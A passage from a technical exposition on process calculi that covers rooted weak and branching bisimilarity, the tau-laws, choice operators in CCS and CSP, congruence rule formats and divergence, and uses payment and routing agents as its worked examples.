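To replace both components of a choice, one replaces them one after the other and uses transitivity.

The other operators preserve rooted weak bisimilarity. In P ∥ T, a hidden first step may come from P, from T, or from a synchronization between them. Q ∥ T can always match it with at least one hidden step, because a synchronization is itself a hidden step. Prefixing two weakly bisimilar processes P and Q with the same action α makes them rooted weakly bisimilar, because α.P and α.Q both begin with α and then continue as P and Q. Bengtson and Tian have both checked by machine that rooted weak bisimilarity is a congruence.

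Branching bisimilarity breaks under choice for the same reason and has a similar repair. In the definition that Aceto, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Non finite axiomatisability of weak bisimulation-based congruences*, use, rooted branching bisimilarity requires every first step, hidden or observable, to have an answer of exactly one step with the same label. The states after it must be branching bisimilar. This is stricter than the root condition for weak bisimilarity even when the first step is observable. The agents

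pay + τ.(pay + cancel) and cancel + τ.(pay + cancel)

are branching bisimilar and also rooted weakly bisimilar. They are not rooted branching bisimilar, because only one of them can pay without taking a hidden step first. An engineer who runs the branching check and then wants to place the agent in a choice needs the rooted version of that check. For stable processes there is again no difference between the two versions.

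### No weaker repair would work

The root condition stops one counterexample, and it rejects only pairs of processes that some context can tell apart. Rooted weak bisimilarity is the coarsest congruence inside weak bisimilarity, which means that it contains every other congruence that relates only weakly bisimilar processes.

Tian first gives a general way to turn any equivalence into a congruence. The new relation holds between P and Q if C[P] and C[Q] are equivalent for every context C. It is a congruence because a context inside a context is again a context. It is contained in the original equivalence because the gap alone is a context. It also contains every other congruence inside that equivalence, because any such congruence that relates P and Q also relates C[P] and C[Q] for every C. For weak bisimilarity, this is exactly the relation one would want, but the definition is useless as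 a test because nobody can check infinitely many contexts.

The theorem is that this relation equals ≈ᶜ. Since ≈ᶜ is a congruence contained in weak bisimilarity, P ≈ᶜ Q implies C[P] ≈ C[Q] for every context C, and in particular P + R ≈ Q + R for every R. We still have to derive the root condition from these equivalences, and a single well-chosen R is enough.

Let c be an observable action that neither P nor Q can ever do, and suppose that P + c ≈ Q + c. We want to show that P ≈ᶜ Q.

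Suppose P can take a hidden step P –τ→ P′. Then P + c –τ→ P′ as well, and Q + c must match this step with zero or more hidden steps to some S with P′ ≈ S. If it took none, S would be Q + c, which can do c. Since P′ ≈ S, P′ could then also do c, perhaps after some hidden steps, and so could P, which is impossible. Q + c must therefore take at least one hidden step. Since c has no hidden steps, the path comes from Q, so Q =τ⇒ S.

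If P takes an observable step P –a→ P′, then Q + c =a⇒ S for some S with P′ ≈ S. Since a is not c, this path also starts with a step of Q, so Q =a⇒ S. The same argument applies to the steps of Q, which completes the proof.

In the payment example, *cancel* served as c. Engineers can also use the proof's construction to run the rooted check with a tool that only checks weak bisimilarity. They give each system a new starting state with the same first steps as the old one, plus the option of an action c that occurs nowhere else, and then check whether the resulting systems are weakly bisimilar.

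Milner's 1989 book states the theorem under the assumption that P and Q together do not use every available action. Tian found that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that each process has some action it cannot perform as its first observable action. This action may differ between P and Q, and each process may still perform its own later.

### When there is no spare action

An engineer can usually invent a new action name, but a calculus with a fixed, finite set of actions may have no unused ones. Jan Willem Klop found a way around this in the 1980s. Van Glabbeek published it in 2005 in *A Characterisation of Weak Bisimulation Congruence*, which proves the theorem without assuming anything about the number of states or actions.

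Klop's idea is to compare P + a.k with Q + a.k instead of P + c with Q + c. Here a is an ordinary action and k is a stable state, meaning that it has no hidden first step. No state that P or Q can reach may be weakly bisimilar to k. Suppose that P takes a hidden step to P′ and Q + a.k answers by making no move. Then P′ must match the a step from Q + a.k to k, so P can reach a state weakly bisimilar to k, which contradicts the choice of k. Now suppose that P does a and becomes P′. The answer might come from a.k instead of from Q, but it would then end at k, because k has no hidden first step. That would require P′ ≈ k, which the choice of k also rules out. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

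One still has to find k, and one action is enough to build infinitely many candidates:

k₀ = 0
kₙ₊₁ = kₙ + a.kₙ

So k₁ is a, k₂ is a + a.a, and k₃ is a + a.a + a.(a + a.a). From kₙ, the action a can lead to any earlier process in the list, and kₙ can do nothing else. No two of these processes are weakly bisimilar. If some were, take a pair kₘ ≈ kₙ with m < n and m as small as possible. Since kₙ can do a and become kₘ, kₘ must answer by doing a and becoming some kⱼ with j < m and kⱼ ≈ kₘ. That is a pair with a smaller index than m, which cannot exist. (If m is 0, kₘ cannot answer at all.)

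When P and Q have finitely many states, some kₙ is weakly bisimilar to none of them, because the list is infinite and each state is weakly bisimilar to at most one kₙ. When P and Q have infinitely many states, every kₙ may be weakly bisimilar to one of them. Klop's construction then continues the list through the ordinals, which carry on counting after all the natural numbers. At each stage that has no immediate predecessor, the new process is the sum of all the earlier ones. There are more ordinals than states in any set, so some k is always weakly bisimilar to none of the states of P and Q.

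Tian checked both versions in HOL4. The finite-state version follows from HOL4's ordinary rules and covers any agent whose states a verification tool can list in full. Tian's proof of the general version needs sums over arbitrary sets of processes, which the HOL4 type of CCS processes cannot contain, because any set has more subsets than elements. Tian added an axiom stating that such sums exist, but left open whether the logic remains consistent with it and kept this part out of the official HOL4 library. Van Glabbeek's written proof is therefore the better authority for the general theorem.

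### How far apart the two relations are

A lemma due to Hennessy shows how little weak bisimilarity misses. P ≈ Q holds exactly when at least one of the following does:

P ≈ᶜ Q, or P ≈ᶜ τ.Q, or τ.P ≈ᶜ Q

If two processes are weakly bisimilar but not interchangeable, adding one hidden step at the start of one of them makes them interchangeable.

The right-to-left direction is easy because τ.P ≈ P for every P. For the other direction, suppose P ≈ Q. If P has a hidden step to a state that is weakly bisimilar to Q, then P ≈ᶜ τ.Q, because that step matches the initial τ of τ.Q, and τ.Q can match any hidden step of P with its own τ, followed by further steps of Q if needed. If Q has a hidden step to a state that is weakly bisimilar to P, then τ.P ≈ᶜ Q by the same argument. If neither process has such a step, then neither can match the other's hidden first step by standing still. Every match therefore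 includes at least one hidden step, so P ≈ᶜ Q. Tian's machine-checked proof follows this case analysis and obtains the last case from a lemma named after Deng.

An engineer can use the lemma to specify an agent that starts with hidden work. Suppose the specification has no hidden first step, and the agent is weakly bisimilar to it but begins with a hidden step that loads its instructions. The specification can match this step only by taking no step, so the agent's next state is also weakly bisimilar to the specification. Therefore Agent ≈ᶜ τ.Spec. One τ at the front of the specification is enough, however many hidden steps the agent takes to start up. The initial τ is also necessary, because rooted weak bisimilarity never relates a process that has a hidden first step to one that doesn't.

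### The τ-laws

Milner's three τ-laws give conditions for removing or adding hidden steps inside a larger expression. All three hold for ≈ᶜ, so we can apply them to any part of a system.

| Law | Reading |
|---|---|
| α.τ.P = α.P | A hidden step straight after another step makes no difference. |
| P + τ.P = τ.P | If a hidden step leads to P, offering the actions of P before it as well adds nothing. |
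| α.(P + τ.Q) = α.(P + τ.Q) + α.Q | If α can lead to Q by way of a hidden step, an extra α straight to Q adds nothing. |

These laws do not include the simpler equation τ.P = P. It holds for weak bisimilarity, but when P is pay.0, it is the equation that choice breaks. Mennicke notes that for weak bisimilarity the second law can be shortened to P + τ.P = P. This shorter law also fails for ≈ᶜ.

We can use the laws to prove agents equal instead of constructing a relation. Let X be pay + cancel. By the second law, τ.X = X + τ.X = pay + cancel + τ.X. Offering *pay* twice is the same as offering it once, so adding another *pay* to this sum changes nothing, and pay + τ.X = τ.X. The same calculation with *cancel* gives cancel + τ.X = τ.X, so the two agents that rooted branching bisimilarity separated are both equal to τ.(pay + cancel).

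The first law carries most of the practical weight. It makes request.τ.pay equal to request.pay and, applied forty times, removes forty planning steps. Because the equation holds for ≈ᶜ, it remains true when someone puts the agent into a choice:

request.τ.pay + cancel = request.pay + cancel

While the agent waits for a request, the user can still cancel. The request removes that option on both sides of the equation, and the user takes part in the request. If an agent can only start with an observable action, it is therefore safe to replace it in a choice with a weakly bisimilar specification that starts in the same way, however much the agent computes afterwards. This is not safe for an agent that plans first, τ.request.pay, because in τ.request.pay + cancel the planning can remove the option to cancel before the user has requested anything.

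The engineer can also change the context instead of the agent. In the choice start.P + cancel, P runs only after the observable action start. Replacing P with a weakly bisimilar Q is then safe even if only one of them begins with a hidden step, because start.P ≈ᶜ start.Q. If every option of every choice in a system begins with an explicit action, the components after those actions need only the ordinary weak check. Choice operators that a hidden step does not resolve also avoid the problem.

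### Recursive agents and parallel equations

To prove that two recursive agents are equivalent, one can show that both solve the same equation and that the equation has only one solution up to equivalence. Hidden steps break this method, because every process solves X ≈ τ.X. *Unique Solutions of Contractions, CCS, and their HOL Formalisation* (2018) replaces the equation with a contraction, a one-sided version of weak bisimilarity in which the right-hand process must be able to match each step of the left-hand process with at most one step. For example, pay.0 is no longer a solution, because τ.pay.0 needs two steps to pay.

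Choice does not preserve contraction either, so the original uniqueness theorem allowed only restricted forms of choice. A condition on the first step again fixes the problem. The resulting relation, rooted contraction, is the coarsest relation inside contraction that every CCS operator preserves, and it makes the restrictions unnecessary. A system of contractions then has a unique solution up to ≈ᶜ, provided that at least one action, which may be hidden, comes before each unknown. The same kind of condition also works for equivalences that track divergence, an endless run of hidden steps.

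Parallel composition raises a different problem for anyone who wants to reason with equations alone. The usual way to remove ∥ from an expression is the expansion law, which writes out every possible first step. For example,

pay ∥ cancel = pay.cancel + cancel.pay
pay ∥ !pay = pay.!pay + !pay.pay + τ

The law is an infinite family of equations, one for each number of options on the left and on the right. Hennessy and Milner used this family in their axioms for recursion-free CCS, which were ground-complete, meaning that one could derive from them every true equation between processes without variables. Could a finite list of equations also be ground-complete?

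Faron Moller had shown that no finite set of equations axiomatises strong bisimilarity, even with a single action. Aceto and colleagues prove the same for rooted branching bisimilarity, rooted weak bisimilarity and every congruence between the two, in the part of CCS without recursion, restriction or relabelling. Moller's result does not carry over automatically, even though the equations it relies on contain no τ. A proof of such an equation may pass through expressions that do contain τ, so Aceto and colleagues had to rule out that the τ-laws might make a finite set of equations sufficient. As part of this work, they prove that every process in this part of CCS splits into parallel components that cannot be split further, and that these components are unique up to branching bisimilarity and also up to weak bisimilarity.

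The theorem rules out a verifier that decides every question about parallel finite processes by rewriting with a fixed, finite list of equations in the operators of CCS. A program can avoid this limit by generating instances of the expansion law as it needs them. Another way is to add operators to the language, as Bergstra and Klop did when they obtained a finite ground-complete list for rooted weak bisimilarity in a version of ACP with two auxiliary operators. Left merge is parallel composition in which the left side must move first, and communication merge is parallel composition in which the first step must be a synchronization. With these operators, a single equation splits P ∥ Q into three cases: P moves first, Q moves first, or they synchronize. Aceto and colleagues also warn that results of this kind are sensitive to small changes in the set of operators, so theirs does not automatically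 extend to CCS with restriction and recursion. Their theorem does not affect whether one may substitute a specification for an agent, nor does it affect algorithms that compare two finite transition systems state by state.

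## Other kinds of choice and other operators

Milner's + does not preserve weak bisimilarity because a hidden step of one component discards the other. Other choice operators treat hidden steps differently, and several preserve weak bisimilarity with no condition on first steps. Each operator describes a different way of building an agent, so an engineer has to use the one that fits the system, even if its theory is less convenient.

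### Guarded sums

In a guarded sum, every alternative begins with a stated action:

α₁.P₁ + … + αₙ.Pₙ

A guarded sum α₁.P₁ + … + αₙ.Pₙ can only do one of the αᵢ and become the matching Pᵢ. As in the choice start.P + cancel, we can replace P₁ with any weakly bisimilar Q₁, because P₁ has no effect until α₁ has happened.

A guard can also be τ. In τ.pay + cancel, the hidden step still removes the option to cancel, but the τ is part of the sum and stays there whatever process follows it. The processes pay + cancel and τ.pay + cancel, which showed that choice does not preserve weak bisimilarity, have different guards, so replacing the process after a guard cannot turn one into the other.

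Curien's *Concurrency 4 = CCS (2/4)* allows only guarded choice, which makes weak bisimilarity a congruence. This restriction excludes expressions such as P + (Q ∥ R), where one alternative is a whole running system. One can list the first steps of Q ∥ R and use them as guards, but this fixes those steps, and a weakly bisimilar replacement for Q may start differently.

Concurrent ML, an extension of the programming language Standard ML, has something close to guarded sums. Its programmers choose between events, which are delayed computations such as sending or receiving a value on a channel. *A theory of weak bisimulation for Core CML* (Ferreira, Hennessy and Jeffrey, 1998) gives rules in which the computation that builds the events runs first and leaves all of them available. These rules do not entirely remove the usual problem with choice, so the paper uses a pair of relations to handle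 the rest, only one of which is sensitive to hidden first steps.

### External choice

Hoare's CSP has an operator called external choice, written P □ Q. It has two rules, each with a mirror image for Q:

- if P –a→ P′ for an observable action a, then P □ Q –a→ P′;
- if P –τ→ P′, then P □ Q –τ→ P′ □ Q.

An observable action settles the choice P □ Q, while a hidden step changes only the component that takes it. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (2023) quotes Hoare's explanation that "the environment can control which of P and Q will be selected", provided it does so on the very first action. The process τ.pay □ cancel can therefore take its hidden step and become pay □ cancel, where the customer can still cancel.

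To prove that external choice preserves weak bisimilarity, let S contain every pair (P □ T, Q □ T) with P ≈ Q, together with every pair of weakly bisimilar processes. We show that S is a weak bisimulation by checking each step of P □ T.

- P does an observable action a and becomes P′. Since P ≈ Q, there is a path Q ⇒ Q₁ –a→ Q₂ ⇒ Q′ with P′ ≈ Q′. Q □ T can take the hidden steps to Q₁ □ T, then do a, which discards T, and continue to Q′.
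- P takes a hidden step to P′. Then Q ⇒ Q′ for some Q′ with P′ ≈ Q′, and Q □ T can take the same hidden steps to Q′ □ T. If Q answers by standing still, T is still present on both sides.
- T does an observable action and becomes T′. Q □ T can do the same, and both sides are now T′.
- T takes a hidden step to T′. Q □ T can do the same, and the new pair is P □ T′ and Q □ T′.

Every new pair is in S, and the same argument covers the steps of Q □ T. This proof differs from the failed proof for + only in the case where P takes a hidden step.

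### Internal choice

Internal choice, written P ⊓ Q, also has two rules, P ⊓ Q –τ→ P and P ⊓ Q –τ→ Q. In CCS this is τ.P + τ.Q. Hoare describes the selection as happening "without knowledge or control" of the environment. Since τ.P + τ.Q is a guarded sum whose guards are both hidden, internal choice preserves weak bisimilarity by the argument already given.

Congruence does not guarantee that every law one might expect also holds. One would expect

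P ⊓ (Q ⊓ R) = (P ⊓ Q) ⊓ R

but weak bisimilarity rejects it, because the two sides divide the decision into different stages. For the same kind of reason it rejects P □ (Q ⊓ R) = (P □ Q) ⊓ (P □ R). If P has a hidden decision of its own, the left side can settle that decision first, while the right side has to settle the one between Q and R first. Both equations are standard laws of CSP. Van Glabbeek (2017), in *A Branching Time Model of CSP*, therefore bases a model of the language on a version of coupled simulation, the finest equivalence in his survey that satisfies them, and proves that it too is a congruence for external and internal choice.

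### What Milner's + combines

If neither P nor Q has a hidden first step, P + Q behaves exactly like P □ Q. If both begin with an explicit τ, P + Q is an internal choice. "CCS without τ's", a variant of Milner's calculus, replaces + with these two operators.

This leaves mixtures such as cancel + τ.pay, where the customer can cancel until the agent takes its hidden step. CSP can express them with an asymmetric operator called sliding choice, P ▷ Q, which offers the actions of P until a hidden step of the operator itself switches to Q. The switch remains possible after hidden steps of P. *Translating between models of concurrency* (2019) notes that prefix, external choice and hiding can express sliding choice, so it needs no rules of its own. One way is to hide *switch* in P □ switch.Q, where *switch* is a new action. All three operators preserve weak bisimilarity, so sliding choice does too.

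| Operator | Effect of a component's hidden step | Weak bisimilarity | Agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| P + Q | Discards the other component. | Not preserved | Two sub-agents race, and the first to compute anything eliminates the other. |
| α.P + β.Q (guarded sum) | Neither component can move before its guard. | Preserved | Each sub-agent starts only after its own stated action, such as a menu selection. |
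| P □ Q (external choice) | Leaves the other component in place. | Preserved | Both sub-agents prepare, and the user's first action selects one. |
| P ⊓ Q (internal choice) | Neither component can move before the operator's own hidden step selects it. | Preserved | A router selects a sub-agent privately. |
| P ▷ Q (sliding choice) | P's hidden steps leave Q in place. Q cannot move before the switch. | Preserved | The user can accept one offer until the agent moves on to another. |

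A more radical remedy is to make every step reversible. *On Weak Bisimilarities in CCSK* (2026) studies a version of CCS with this property and proves that weak mixed bisimilarity is a congruence even though it abstracts from all hidden steps. In that calculus, τ.pay + cancel and pay + cancel are equivalent, because a process that has taken the τ can undo it and then cancel. This remedy suits an agent only if its internal decisions are reversible.

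### Two routers

Take a router that passes customers to one of two sub-agents. Each sub-agent plans before it offers its action:

Invoices = τ.invoice
Refunds = τ.refund

One router commits privately, and the other waits for the customer:

Private = request.(Invoices ⊓ Refunds)
Waiting = request.(Invoices □ Refunds)

With Private, a customer who wants only a refund may wait forever, because the router may have selected Invoices. With Waiting, both sub-agents can plan, in either order, and the customer then takes the refund, but the other sub-agent's planning is wasted. The routers are not weakly bisimilar, for the same reason as Open and Internal.

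In either router, an engineer can replace Invoices with its specification, *invoice*, because both operators preserve weak bisimilarity. The same replacement would be a mistake in request.(Invoices + Refunds), where the first sub-agent to plan eliminates the other. That system can leave the refund customer stuck, because Invoices may plan first. After the replacement, the system is request.(invoice + τ.refund), and the same customer always gets the refund. An engineer who analysed this simplified model would miss the deadlock.

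Real routers may combine the two designs. *Scriptorium* (2026) describes a library search platform on which people work with several AI agents, among them one called aria for comparing documents and one called clio for citations. A user can address an agent by name, which bypasses the router. Otherwise, a language model classifies the message and returns a target with a confidence score. Below a confidence of 0.7, the router asks a question that lists all the active agents. With only these two agents, and assuming that the user answers the question by naming one, a model is

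Router = at_aria.Aria + at_clio.Clio + request.(τ.Aria + τ.Clio + τ.clarify.(at_aria.Aria + at_clio.Clio))

Every choice here is a guarded sum, so one can verify Aria and Clio separately and put their specifications into the router. The user loses control in this model because a request may lead to a state in which only one agent is available. The clarifying question keeps both available. How often each happens depends on the threshold, and modelling that frequency requires probabilistic choice.

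An agent can also make a private selection that does not yet rule out other options. In an invoice task from *Do Not Restart* (2026), a model selects one outstanding invoice, and the selection becomes binding when the user confirms it, before the agent has called any tool. A specification can name that confirmation as the action that settles the choice. A second model that later takes over the task is then not allowed to switch to another invoice.

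### Rule formats

*Compositionality in Coalgebraic Trace Semantics* (2026) remarks that, for process languages in general, proving congruence separately for each operator is laborious. A rule format replaces these proofs with conditions on the shape of the language's rules. If all the rules satisfy them, a theorem guarantees that the equivalence is a congruence.

Bard Bloom published formats for weak bisimilarity, branching bisimilarity and their rooted versions in 1995. Van Glabbeek, in *On Cool Congruence Formats for Weak Bisimulations*, restates them more simply. A rule has premises about what the components can do and a conclusion about what the whole system can then do. The basic format for weak bisimilarity, which has the name "simply WB cool", requires the following:

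1. No premise says that a component is unable to do something.
2. No rule has two premises about the same component.
3. If some rule has a premise about a component, there is also a patience rule for it, which lets the component take a hidden step and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. No other rule has a premise about a hidden step.
4. If a rule can put a component that has just moved into some position, there is a patience rule for that position as well.
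5. If a rule has a premise about a component's step, its result may contain the component's new state but not its old one.

The conditions follow from the form of a weak transition. Suppose a rule uses a component's action a, and we replace the component with a weakly bisimilar one that needs hidden steps before and after a. The patience rule for the component lets the earlier hidden steps happen inside the operator, and the original rule then applies. The later hidden steps happen wherever the rule has put the component, so that position needs a patience rule too. The component's old state must not remain in the result because, in the replacement, it would be the state just before a, which weak bisimilarity does not constrain.

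External choice satisfies the format because its rule for hidden steps is a patience rule. Guarded sums and internal choice satisfy it because their rules have no premises. Milner's + does not, because its rule for a hidden step discards the other component and so is not a patience rule. All the other CCS operators satisfy the format.

A format gives only a sufficient condition for an operator to preserve weak bisimilarity. Replication, for example, preserves it but violates the restriction on old states, because each new parallel copy leaves the original in place. Van Glabbeek posed the problem of finding a format that covers a small language with replication and two auxiliary operators.

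### An operator that separates weakly bisimilar agents

The display that told Eager from Window by showing which actions were possible is an operator of van Glabbeek's. Call it Show. Its rules are

- if P –α→ P′, then Show(P) –α→ Show(P′);
- if P –a→ P′ for an observable action a, then Show(P) –can_a→ Show(P).

By the second rule, Show can signal that P could do a without changing P's state. The processes a + τ.b and a + τ.b + b, which have the form of Window and Eager after the request, are weakly bisimilar. When Show is applied to each, only the second has the trace *can_b* followed by a. So neither weak bisimilarity nor trace equivalence is a congruence for Show.

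Show breaks only the restriction on old states, because its second rule has a premise about a step of P and keeps P in the result. Branching bisimilarity does not need this restriction. Suppose P and Q are branching bisimilar and P can do a, while Q must first take hidden steps to some Q₁. Show(P) does *can_a* and remains Show(P). Show(Q) matches this by moving to Show(Q₁) and doing *can_a* there. Branching bisimilarity requires P to be equivalent to Q₁, so Show(P) and Show(Q₁) still match. The processes above fail this requirement, because Q₁ is b, which is not even weakly bisimilar to a + τ.b + b.

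The format for branching bisimilarity also drops the requirement that a component's new position have a patience rule, since a branching answer ends with the action and needs no hidden steps afterwards. This admits a supervisor that freezes an agent, internal computation included, as soon as the agent accepts a request:

- if P –request→ P′, then Freeze(P) –request→ Held(P′);
- if P –τ→ P′, then Freeze(P) –τ→ Freeze(P′);
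- Held(P) –resume→ P.

Freeze separates the weakly bisimilar agents Window and Shortcut. Shortcut can go to Held(pay), while Window can only go to Held(cancel + τ.pay), because its hidden step has to wait until the supervisor resumes it. After *resume*, only Window still offers *cancel*.

### Formats for the rooted relations

The rooted formats divide operators into tame and wild. Tame operators satisfy the format for the unrooted relation. Wild operators, such as Milner's +, may break it, but no rule may have a wild operator in its result, so they affect only the first step.

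For rooted weak bisimilarity, wild operators must meet a further condition. If a component must take hidden steps before the action that a rule uses, the system must be able to take those steps and still perform the action. The operator + meets this condition because a hidden step from P to P′ also takes P + Q to P′. Rooted branching bisimilarity needs no such condition, because it requires a single step to match each first step. The rules for its wild operators may also have premises about what a component cannot do.

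Rooted weak bisimilarity is not a congruence for communication merge, the form of parallel composition that must start with a synchronization. By the second τ-law, τ.pay and τ.pay + pay are rooted weakly bisimilar. When merged with !pay.receipt, τ.pay + pay can synchronize on *pay* and then perform *receipt*, but τ.pay gets stuck because it cannot synchronize in its first step. Rooted branching bisimilarity is a congruence for this operator because it distinguishes τ.pay from τ.pay + pay. To keep rooted weak bisimilarity, Bergstra and Klop used a variant in which either side may take hidden steps before the synchronization.

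A finer equivalence may be preserved by more operators than a coarser one or by fewer, because it requires a closer match both between the components and between the composed systems. For these formats, the finer equivalence admits more operators, and van Glabbeek knows of no useful operator that preserves some coarser equivalence of this kind but not rooted branching bisimilarity.

Bloom said that his format for rooted weak bisimilarity had a "horrible definition", and thought that premises about what a component cannot do were incompatible with weak equivalences. In *Divide and Congruence II*, Fokkink and van Glabbeek (2016) found formats that allow such premises under restrictions. They start from a logic in which two systems satisfy the same formulas exactly when they are equivalent. They then restrict the rules so that each formula about a composed system can be broken into formulas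 of the same logic about its components. *Divide and Congruence III* (2019) extends the method to equivalences that track divergence. In *Abstract Congruence Criteria for Weak Bisimilarity*, Tsampas, Williams and colleagues (2020) replace conditions on the form of individual rules with three general criteria on the semantics, and relate these criteria to the basic format described above.

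## Hidden computation that never ends

In the examples so far, the payment agent has planned for one step or for forty, and then paid. Weak bisimilarity does not limit the number of planning steps or require the planning to end. Process theorists call an endless run of hidden steps a divergence.

### Two agents that may never act

Consider

Ponder = τ.Ponder + pay.0
Loop = τ.Loop

At any moment Ponder can either pay or take another planning step, which brings it back to where it was. Loop only plans.

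Ponder is weakly bisimilar to pay.0 by the relation {(Ponder, pay.0), (0, 0)}, because pay.0 can match each of Ponder's planning steps by doing nothing, and each can match the other's payment. Loop is weakly bisimilar to 0 by the relation {(Loop, 0)}. Both relations are also branching bisimulations, so these agents pass the stricter check too.

A customer who is ready to be paid will get the money from pay.0, assuming that a system does not halt in a state where it can still take a step. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, call this assumption progress and note that without it, no interesting requirement that something eventually happens would hold of any system. Ponder satisfies progress but may still never pay, because it can keep taking planning steps forever. If we treat Ponder and pay.0 as equal, we lose the guarantee that the payment will come.

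The customer gets nothing from either Loop or 0, but equating them loses the guarantee that the agent's hidden computation ends. An operator can see that 0 has no steps left (a deadlock) and start a replacement, while Loop keeps using computing time and appears to be working (a livelock). Katoen and Noll justify equating them by arguing that one can observe a process only by interacting with it, and neither process interacts.

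Weak bisimilarity does detect a livelock if the specification still offers an action. Loop is not weakly bisimilar to pay.0, because no number of hidden steps leads it to a payment. Groote and de Vink describe a real fault of this kind in a protocol from Tanenbaum's textbook on computer networks. If an acknowledgement got lost at the wrong moment, one side could resend its data forever without an answer, unless traffic in the other direction released it. Implementers had not noticed the fault in a decade. Comparing the protocol with a queue under weak bisimilarity would expose the fault, because resending alone never leads back to a state that accepts new data.

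### The fair reading and Koomen's rule

The usual defence of Ponder ≈ pay.0 is that a process that can leave a loop of hidden steps eventually will. Katoen and Noll illustrate this with a polling process due to Koomen. In terms of payments, it is an agent that alternates between two offers:

OfferPay = pay.0 + τ.OfferCancel
OfferCancel = cancel.0 + τ.OfferPay

Both states are weakly bisimilar to pay.0 + cancel.0. A customer who wants to cancel may find only *pay* available, but under the fair reading the agent keeps offering *cancel* again until the customer succeeds.

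Koomen's fair abstraction rule makes this reading into a law for calculating with processes. Suppose that X = i.X + Y, where i is an action that the modeller is about to hide. After hiding i in both X and Y, one may conclude

X = τ.Y

The rule replaces the loop with one hidden step. Substituting *plan* for i and pay.0 for Y gives Ponder = τ.pay.0, and substituting 0 for Y instead gives Loop = τ.0. For a loop through two states, X₁ = i.X₂ + Y₁ and X₂ = j.X₁ + Y₂, hiding i and j gives X₁ = τ.(Y₁ + Y₂), which covers the polling agent.

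The rule is sound for rooted weak bisimilarity. Y can match each τ step of the loop by doing nothing, so X ≈ Y. The root condition requires an actual τ step to match the first one, and τ.Y has one. For rooted branching bisimilarity, the rule needs a τ in front of both sides, τ.X = τ.Y, because X can start with an action of Y and τ.Y cannot. Van Glabbeek (2019), in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, credits the soundness proof for weak bisimilarity to Baeten, Bergstra and Klop.

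The fair reading rests on an assumption that van Glabbeek calls full fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner define it by the goals a system is then guaranteed to reach, which are those that remain reachable from every state the system can get to. They prove that, for a system with finitely many states, this guarantee is equivalent to reaching the goal with probability 1 whatever fixed, positive probabilities the transitions have. If Ponder pays with probability p on each turn, the probability that it is still planning after n turns is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero for every positive p. An engineer can assume full fairness without knowing p, but one who knows p can also work out how long the customer will wait.

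Some systems cannot be verified without this assumption. The alternating bit protocol sends messages over a line that may lose them, and resends each one until an acknowledgement arrives. If the line could lose every message forever, no protocol would work, and all of them would fail the check regardless of their logic. Verifying an agent that repeats a call to an unreliable tool requires the same assumption, which is reasonable provided that the tool does sometimes answer.

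### When the loop may never end

Van Glabbeek and Höfner consider such cases exceptional and fairness assumptions "by default" unwarranted. In one of their examples, Alice can at any moment either answer Bob's call or do something else, such as eat an apple. Fairness implies that they will eventually talk, because answering always remains possible, but Alice may not want to talk to Bob.

A similar mistake is easy to make with an agent that serves several people. Let

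Desk = serveA.Desk + serveB.Desk

An engineer who cares only about customer B hides *serveA*. The result is weakly bisimilar to an agent that only serves B, over and over, but this doesn't guarantee that B will be served, because Desk may serve A forever. The hidden loop is a series of decisions by the agent or its customers, and nothing in the model requires those decisions ever to favour B.

The argument from probability also has a gap. Van Glabbeek points out that the chance of success on each turn can stay positive but shrink too fast for eventual success to be certain. If an agent stops planning with probability 1/4 on the first turn, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, it plans forever with probability 1/2. A referee of his paper objected that an agent whose probabilities change is not returning to the same state, so a finite loop is the wrong model. The objection is correct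 but of little help to an engineer who has already modelled the agent as a finite loop. For example, an agent that adds each abandoned plan to its notes is in a new situation on every turn, but Ponder represents all these situations by one state.

The software that runs the agent can also invalidate the fair reading. If the software allows an observable action only when no hidden step is possible, pay.0 performs pay at once and Ponder never does. Process theory models such software with a priority operator. Luttik (2020), in *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity*, lists priority among the operators that do not preserve branching bisimilarity, even with a root condition.

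### Preserving divergence

One might try to repair branching bisimilarity by adding that a state that can diverge may be related only to states that can diverge. Luttik gives an example to show that this is not enough. A version with payments is

Hover = τ.Hover + pay.0 + τ.Loop
Drop = pay.0 + τ.Loop

Both agents can diverge, and the relation that pairs Hover with Drop, Loop with Loop, and 0 with 0 meets the proposed condition. But Hover can plan forever while the payment is still possible, whereas Drop can do so only after the payment has become impossible.

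The definition therefore has to look at the states along the endless run. A branching bisimulation R preserves divergence if it satisfies the following condition, and the same condition with s and t exchanged:

- if s R t, and there is an endless run s = s₀ –τ→ s₁ –τ→ s₂ –τ→ … with sₖ R t for every k, then t can take one or more hidden steps to a state t′ with sₖ R t′ for some k.

Two states are divergence-preserving branching bisimilar if some relation of this kind relates them. If R relates every state on the run to t, t could match the whole run without taking a step, but the condition requires it to take at least one hidden step. If the run reaches a state that R does not relate to t, the ordinary branching condition already requires this. Repeating the argument gives t an endless hidden run of its own.

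The pair Ponder and pay.0 now fails, because pay.0 has no hidden step, and the pair Loop and 0 fails too. Hover and Drop fail as a pair because Drop's only hidden step leads to Loop, which can never pay. An agent that plans for forty steps and then pays still passes against pay.0, because the agent has no endless run.

An older definition requires t to have a complete endless run whose states are all related to those on the run of s. *Branching Bisimilarity with Explicit Divergence* (2008) proves that several such conditions give the same equivalence. Even proving transitivity takes some care, because composing two relations that satisfy the older condition may give one that does not.

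De Nicola and Vaandrager had earlier proposed divergence-sensitive branching bisimilarity, which separates Ponder from pay.0 but still equates Loop with 0. Luttik objects that parallel composition does not preserve this equivalence. It separates 0 ∥ pay.0, which can take only one step, the payment, from Loop ∥ pay.0, which can take Loop's steps forever. Divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity is the coarsest equivalence contained in De Nicola and Vaandrager's that parallel composition preserves.

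A busy component arguably should not hold up an unrelated one. Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose an assumption called justness, which is stronger than progress but weaker than most forms of fairness. It says that once a step is possible, at least one of the components it needs must eventually take part in some step. Under justness, Loop ∥ pay.0 eventually pays, because Loop's steps do not involve the component that pays. Ponder may still plan forever, because its planning steps involve the same component that would have to pay.

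### Divergence as arbitrary behaviour

The standard model of Hoare's CSP is stricter about divergence. It describes a process by its failures and its divergences, which are the traces after which the process may diverge. Once a process may diverge, the model treats it as able to do or refuse anything from then on. This makes divergence the worst possible behaviour, and an agent that may diverge cannot satisfy a specification that rules divergence out.

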